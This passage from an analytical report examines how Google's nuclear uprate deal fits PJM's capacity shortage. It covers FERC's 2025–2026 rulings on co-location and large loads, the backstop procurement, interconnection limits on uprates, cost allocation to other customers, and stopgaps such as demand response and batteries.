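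None of the four is the BWRX-300, which may be the easiest SMR to build repeatedly. In September 2026 the NRC issued TVA a construction permit for one at Clinch River in Tennessee, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). TVA can learn from the work at Darlington, which is several years ahead.

Even if reactors get cheaper as developers build more of them, the first customers may not get most of the benefit. Amazon could pay for X-energy's expensive early reactors, and Microsoft could then buy cheaper ones. This gives every company a reason to wait for another to buy first. Amazon's stake in X-energy partly solves the problem, because the shares should gain value if other customers place orders. Google's framework with Kairos may do something similar by giving Google a place in line for later plants.

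The potential supply is still a strong reason to try SMRs. Fidlow estimates that uprates can add about 5 GW across the US, while the IEA counts 45 GW of SMRs planned for data centers worldwide. Many of those SMRs will probably never run, but SMR construction, unlike uprates, isn't limited by the number of existing reactors. A hyperscaler could also afford a failed first plant. Even at $20,000 per kW, Hermes 2 would cost about $1 billion, less than a quarter of the cost of Constellation's uprates.

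If it follows the Cascade timetable above, a project that has not yet applied for a permit will need at least five or six years to produce power, and developers will want some operating experience before they build in large numbers. SMRs can therefore be cheap in the late 2030s only if customers pay high prices for the first ones now.

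## Grid rules and who pays in PJM

In PJM, new capacity is worth more to a hyperscaler than existing capacity, because the grid is short of power and the companies have promised to bring their own. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have joined the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which the White House introduced in March 2026. Its members promise to pay for power from "new or otherwise additive power plants", a phrase that PJM (2026) quotes in a proposal to FERC. The 890 MW of uprates in Google's deal easily fit that wording, but the 2,700 MW from existing plants fits only if some of those plants would otherwise have closed.

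### How short PJM is

In July 2026 PJM held its capacity auction for the year starting in June 2028. It bought 138,318 MW, which was 6,831 MW (almost 5%) less than its reliability requirement, the amount it thinks it needs to keep outages rare. The price was $325 per MW per day, the highest the rules allowed, according to Gayed's investor article *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (2026). Certrec reports that the previous auction also fell short, by about 6,600 MW.

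High prices haven't yet brought much new supply. Only 525 MW of the capacity PJM bought in July came from new plants and uprates. Google's agreement covers 890 MW, which is more than that but only 13% of the shortfall. Meta's 433 MW from Vistra and Amazon's 190 MW at Calvert Cliffs are also in PJM and would bring the figure to 22%, but the last of those uprates isn't due until 2034.

The price cap weakens the incentive to build. FERC extended it in April 2026 to limit volatility while PJM redesigns the market, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026). Without the cap, the July price would have been about $555, according to a Dow Jones simulation that Gayed cites. For a reactor with a 93% capacity factor, that would be worth about $25 per MWh produced, compared with $15 at the capped price. For 890 MW, the difference is about $75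 million a year.

Gayed calculates that capacity payments at the capped price would take about 41 years to repay the investment in Google's uprates, and concludes that the uprates need a contract to fund them. The arithmetic is right but leaves out energy sales, which at $50 per MWh would bring in more than three times as much. At July's capacity price, an uprate would earn about $65 per MWh from energy and capacity together. That is somewhat more than the $59 in the earlier example, which assumed a capacity price of $200, but still close to the $60 that the capital alone costs at an 8% return.

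Data centers are the main reason demand is growing. PJM's 2025 forecast had peak demand rising by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for about 30 GW of that. PJM's independent Market Monitor estimated that data centers accounted for about $23 billion of the roughly $47 billion that the three auctions before July 2026 cost customers. That estimate includes data centers that PJM expected but that had not yet been built.

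### FERC's order on co-location

In December 2025, a year after refusing to expand the arrangement at Susquehanna, FERC ordered PJM to write general rules for co-location. PJM's tariff, the rulebook for using its grid, had no clear terms for co-located customers, and FERC found that this led to unequal treatment, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders PJM to Establish Terms and Conditions in Its Tariff* (2025).

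Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* describes four options that a co-located data center would have. The data center could pay for full grid service on all its demand, or take interruptible service until the grid can provide full service. It could also reserve a fixed amount of grid power, either as a firm commitment or on terms that let PJM interrupt the supply.

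The firm reservation has the largest effect on capacity, because PJM would buy capacity only for the reserved amount. If a 1,000 MW data center next to a reactor reserved 200 MW, PJM wouldn't have to buy capacity for the other 800 MW. But if the reactor previously supplied the grid, PJM would also lose 800 MW of supply.

FERC doesn't allow an existing plant to withdraw capacity from the grid until the network upgrades needed for reliability are in service, and the plant's owner has to pay for them, according to BCLP's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. The upgrades protect the lines but don't replace the lost generation. FERC made no findings on the capacity market or on whether the region would have enough supply. In June 2026 it accepted some of the terms for the new services and required more changes, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC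 Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026).

The condition makes co-location with an existing reactor slower and more expensive. It presumably wouldn't apply to the extra output from an uprate, since the grid has never relied on that output.

### PJM's plan for data centers to bring their own capacity

On 13 August 2026 PJM asked FERC to approve rules for customers of 50 MW or more that start up after 1 June 2027. A data center could arrange for new capacity to match its peak demand, an option PJM called "Bring Your Own New Capacity". If it didn't, PJM could have the data center's power cut first in a shortage.

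Capacity already on the system before June 2027 wouldn't count. The proposal would have treated the four nuclear routes very differently:

| Route | Would it have counted as new capacity? |
|---|---|
| Running plant | No |
| Uprate | Yes, if both the plant's capacity and its rights to deliver capacity to the grid increase |
| Restart | Probably, if the plant closed before 10 April 2026 |
| SMR | Yes, as a new plant |

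Batteries and new agreements by other customers to cut their demand would also have counted. Owners of new power plants or batteries would have had to offer the capacity in PJM's auctions at a price of zero for ten years, to ensure that PJM bought it. PJM argued that this would be roughly neutral for other customers, because the auction would gain equal amounts of supply and demand.

PJM would have credited an uprate by its accredited capacity, which allows for the chance that the plant is unavailable when supply is tight:

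peak demand covered = accredited capacity / forecast pool requirement

The forecast pool requirement is the accredited capacity that PJM needs for each MW of expected peak demand. If a reactor were accredited at 95% of its capacity and the requirement were 0.93, Google's 890 MW of uprates would count as 846 MW. That would cover a data center with a peak demand of about 909 MW, or roughly 1 MW of demand for each MW of uprates.

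The credit would have started only when the uprate cleared an auction for the relevant year. A data center that opened in 2028 and relied on an uprate due in 2031 would therefore have had no cover for three years unless it found another source.

Data centers without enough new capacity could still have connected. In a shortage, PJM would have told the local utility how many megawatts to cut, and the utility would have done so under state rules. The data center could have switched to its own backup generators. POWER Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* explains that PJM would have called on these customers before using its existing programs that pay others to cut demand. The cuts would have applied only to demand not covered by new capacity, and only up to the size of the region's shortage. With a 4,000 MW shortage and 8,000 MW of uncovered demand,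 for example, PJM could have asked each area to cut up to half of its uncovered demand.

From the 2029/30 auction, PJM would also have stopped buying capacity for these customers. This part of the plan would have done the most to hold down household bills, because new data centers could no longer have raised the auction price without adding supply.

### FERC's decision

FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October 2026, three days after Google and Constellation announced their agreement. It kept only the definition of a large load as 50 MW or more and a registry of such customers.

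FERC objected mainly that states, not PJM, regulate retail customers. It found that parts of the plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed" (order quoted by Gayed). Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that the plan also appeared discriminatory.

PJM had tried to avoid the problem by leaving the cuts to utilities and states. But the plan largely repeated a 2025 proposal that PJM had dropped, partly because data center groups and others warned of legal challenges. Tom Rutigliano of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, told Canary Media that the new version had ended up close to where PJM started.

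As a result, a data center that brings no new capacity faces no special risk of being cut off under PJM's rules, and Google gets no formal credit for its uprates. In the next auction, due to start on 9 December 2026, PJM will probably still buy capacity for data centers that bring none. However, states can set their own conditions, and PJM can file a new plan. Google's uprates would probably count under any later rule because they easily fit a definition of new capacity, but its 2,700 MW from existing plants probably wouldn't.

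### The emergency procurement

PJM also planned a one-time purchase of new capacity, the Reliability Backstop Procurement. Winning bidders would get commitments of 15 years instead of the usual one, at an average price of up to $555 per MW per day. PJM had meant to accept offers from 30 September to 21 October 2026.

On 29 September FERC accepted the basic design but suspended it until 28 February 2027 and opened a hearing on who should pay. PJM postponed the purchase, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*.

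The original target was 6,800 MW, which would have cost up to $1.4 billion a year at the maximum average price. Investment bank analysts quoted in Howland's *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026) said the target could have been as low as 630 MW by November, because utilities had cut their forecasts of demand from large customers. At the same price, that would cost up to about $130 million a year.

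A change this large within a few months is a good reason to treat the shortfall with caution. The 6,831 MW figure also depends on forecasts of how many data centers will open. If developers have proposed the same project in several places, or can't get enough chips, PJM will need less new capacity and Google's uprates will be worth less to the grid. However, when PJM filed the plan in the summer, it still expected data center demand to grow by as much as 70 GW by 2038.

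PJM would charge each utility's area according to its share of the forecast growth. States would then decide how to split the bill between data centers and everyone else in the area. PJM said the plan would succeed only if states protected their retail customers from cost shifts, according to Howland (2026) in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*.

### Do uprates avoid connection delays?

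An uprate has a large advantage over a new plant because the reactor is already connected to the grid, but the grid must still be able to carry the extra output. To sell that output as capacity, the owner needs more capacity interconnection rights, unless the plant already has spare ones. Getting them can require a PJM study and payments for network upgrades. The owner could avoid this by selling the extra output only as energy when the lines can carry it, but it would lose the capacity payments for that output, and under PJM's August proposal the uprate wouldn't have counted as new capacity.

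An uprate's effect on the grid depends heavily on its size. Adding 19 MW to a reactor by installing a better flow meter is unlikely to overload anything. Adding about 340 MW at Limerick is more like connecting a medium-sized gas plant. Before FERC granted a waiver, the Crane restart faced limits on its deliveries until 2030, even though it was at an existing site. Larger uprates could face similar limits.

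PJM has a faster connection track, but many of Google's uprates may not qualify. The track has a minimum project size, requires projects to be operating within three years, and closes at the end of 2027, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves PJM's Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track* (2026). A project that applied just before the deadline would have to be running by about the end of 2030, which rules out the uprates due in 2031 and 2032. The deposits are less of an obstacle. They are $15,000 per MW plus $500,000 for the study, or about $1.7 million for an 81 MW uprate, compared with an average project cost of $390 million.

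For most uprates, the connection study probably won't delay the project, because the owner can go through it during the years it takes the NRC to review the application and factories to make the parts. The main risk is that the study will show a need for new high-voltage lines, which can take longer to build than the uprate itself. Uprates therefore avoid most of the delay a new plant faces, but the grid can still limit them.

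Their advantage may also shrink. In November 2026 PJM proposed to study large customers and new generation together in a one-year review, as Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. This followed a June order requiring grid operators to justify or change their rules for large customers, according to the law firm White & Case. If FERC approves the proposal and PJM keeps to the schedule, new plants will spend less time waiting for studies, though they will still take time to build.

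### What a contract leaves for everyone else

Consider a region with 10,000 MW of supply where a 1,000 MW data center opens. For simplicity, the example ignores reserves and accreditation, which roughly cancel out for a reactor:

| Data center's contract | Total supply | Data center's use | Left for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | 10,000 MW | 0 | 10,000 MW |
| 1,000 MW of existing output | 10,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 9,000 MW |
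| 1,000 MW of uprates, before they are finished | 10,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 9,000 MW |
| 1,000 MW of uprates, once finished | 11,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 10,000 MW |
| Google's mix of 25% uprates and 75% existing output, once finished | 10,250 MW | 1,000 MW | 9,250 MW |

The data center's new demand leaves less power for the others, and a contract for existing output does nothing to offset that. The others would have the same 9,000 MW if the data center opened without a contract and bought its 1,000 MW from the market. But they are no worse off if the contract keeps open a plant that would otherwise have closed, because the region would have had only 9,000 MW without the data center and its contract.

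The loss normally raises the capacity price that other customers pay. At the volume PJM bought in July, each extra $10 per MW per day costs all customers together about $500 million a year. But when the price is already at the cap, new demand can't raise it and instead increases the shortfall. Customers then face a higher risk of outages and perhaps a share of the cost of an emergency procurement.

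### Do other customers really pay nothing?

Corio says other grid customers will pay none of the costs, which is probably true of the $4.3 billion of upgrades. Constellation sells into a competitive market, so it can't add its spending to household bills as a regulated utility could. It will recover the money from Google.

Taxpayers are likely to contribute, however. If Constellation claimed the federal production credit for all 890 MW, it would receive about $218 million a year for ten years.

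Transmission costs are a bigger gap in the claim. Data centers need new lines and substations, and PJM spreads the cost of many network upgrades across a wide area. In July, consumer advocates from five states said FERC's June order had failed to address who pays for these upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). Their complaint applies whether a data center's power comes from an uprate or an old reactor. FERC commissioner Judy Chang has argued for a minimum charge so that large customers pay for their reliance on the transmission system.

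The claim also covers only the uprates. If the 2,700 MW contract serves new data centers that PJM's forecast doesn't already include, their demand would increase July's shortfall by more than a third. The forecast may well include them, and Google might have built them without this contract, but it would still be misleading to apply "none of the costs" to the whole 3,590 MW package.

The Market Monitor proposed a much stricter rule, under which large customers would wait in a queue until the region has enough capacity and transmission to serve them. In November 2025 it filed a complaint to establish that PJM could refuse to connect them before then, but FERC denied it, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*. Under the Monitor's approach, a contract for existing output wouldn't get a data center connected any sooner because it adds no capacity, while an uprate would help once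 it was running.

That rule would have protected other customers well, but it would have left finished data centers idle for years. Constellation's Dominguez takes the opposite view, in which his company has a commercial interest, that existing plants are the foundation of supply for data centers. His case on timing is strong, since a data center takes one to two years to build and no sizable new plant is likely to be ready that soon. But that doesn't by itself mean other customers should pay for the wait.

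### Filling the gap until the uprates arrive

If 890 MW of data centers opened at the start of 2028, and a fifth of Google's uprates came online at the end of each year from 2028 to 2032, the new supply would arrive on average three years after the demand. Over those five years, the uprates would produce about 23 million MWh less than the data centers used, roughly as much as the 2,700 MW contract supplies in a year. Existing plants can provide that energy, but they don't add capacity to meet PJM's peak demand.

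Demand response can arrive much faster. According to T&D World's *PJM Board Seeks FERC Approval on Data Center Curtailments*, Google is funding a program of up to 100 MW in PJM, in which the company Voltus pools small energy resources at homes and businesses. The agreement runs for three years, so it could cover part of the wait for a reactor uprate. PJM's August proposal would have allowed demand response to count at first and a new plant to take over later.

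The hybrid contracts that Constellation announced in November, which Martucci describes, apply the same idea. The reactors provide steady energy from the first day, and the added resources supply capacity when PJM is short. PJM's shortage mostly occurs in a limited number of hours, so a battery that charges at night and discharges during an evening peak can help long before a reactor uprate is ready.

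Matching a reactor takes a lot of batteries, though. If PJM accredited batteries at 50% of their power, covering a 1,000 MW data center would take about 1,900 MW of them. Batteries also don't generate electricity, so with existing reactors already running at nearly full power, the extra electricity for the data center and the batteries' losses would have to come from other plants, which in PJM would mostly be gas-fired. New generation would avoid this problem but would have to go through the connection process. Demand response avoids it only to the extent that customers use less electricity overall, instead of shifting their use to another hour.
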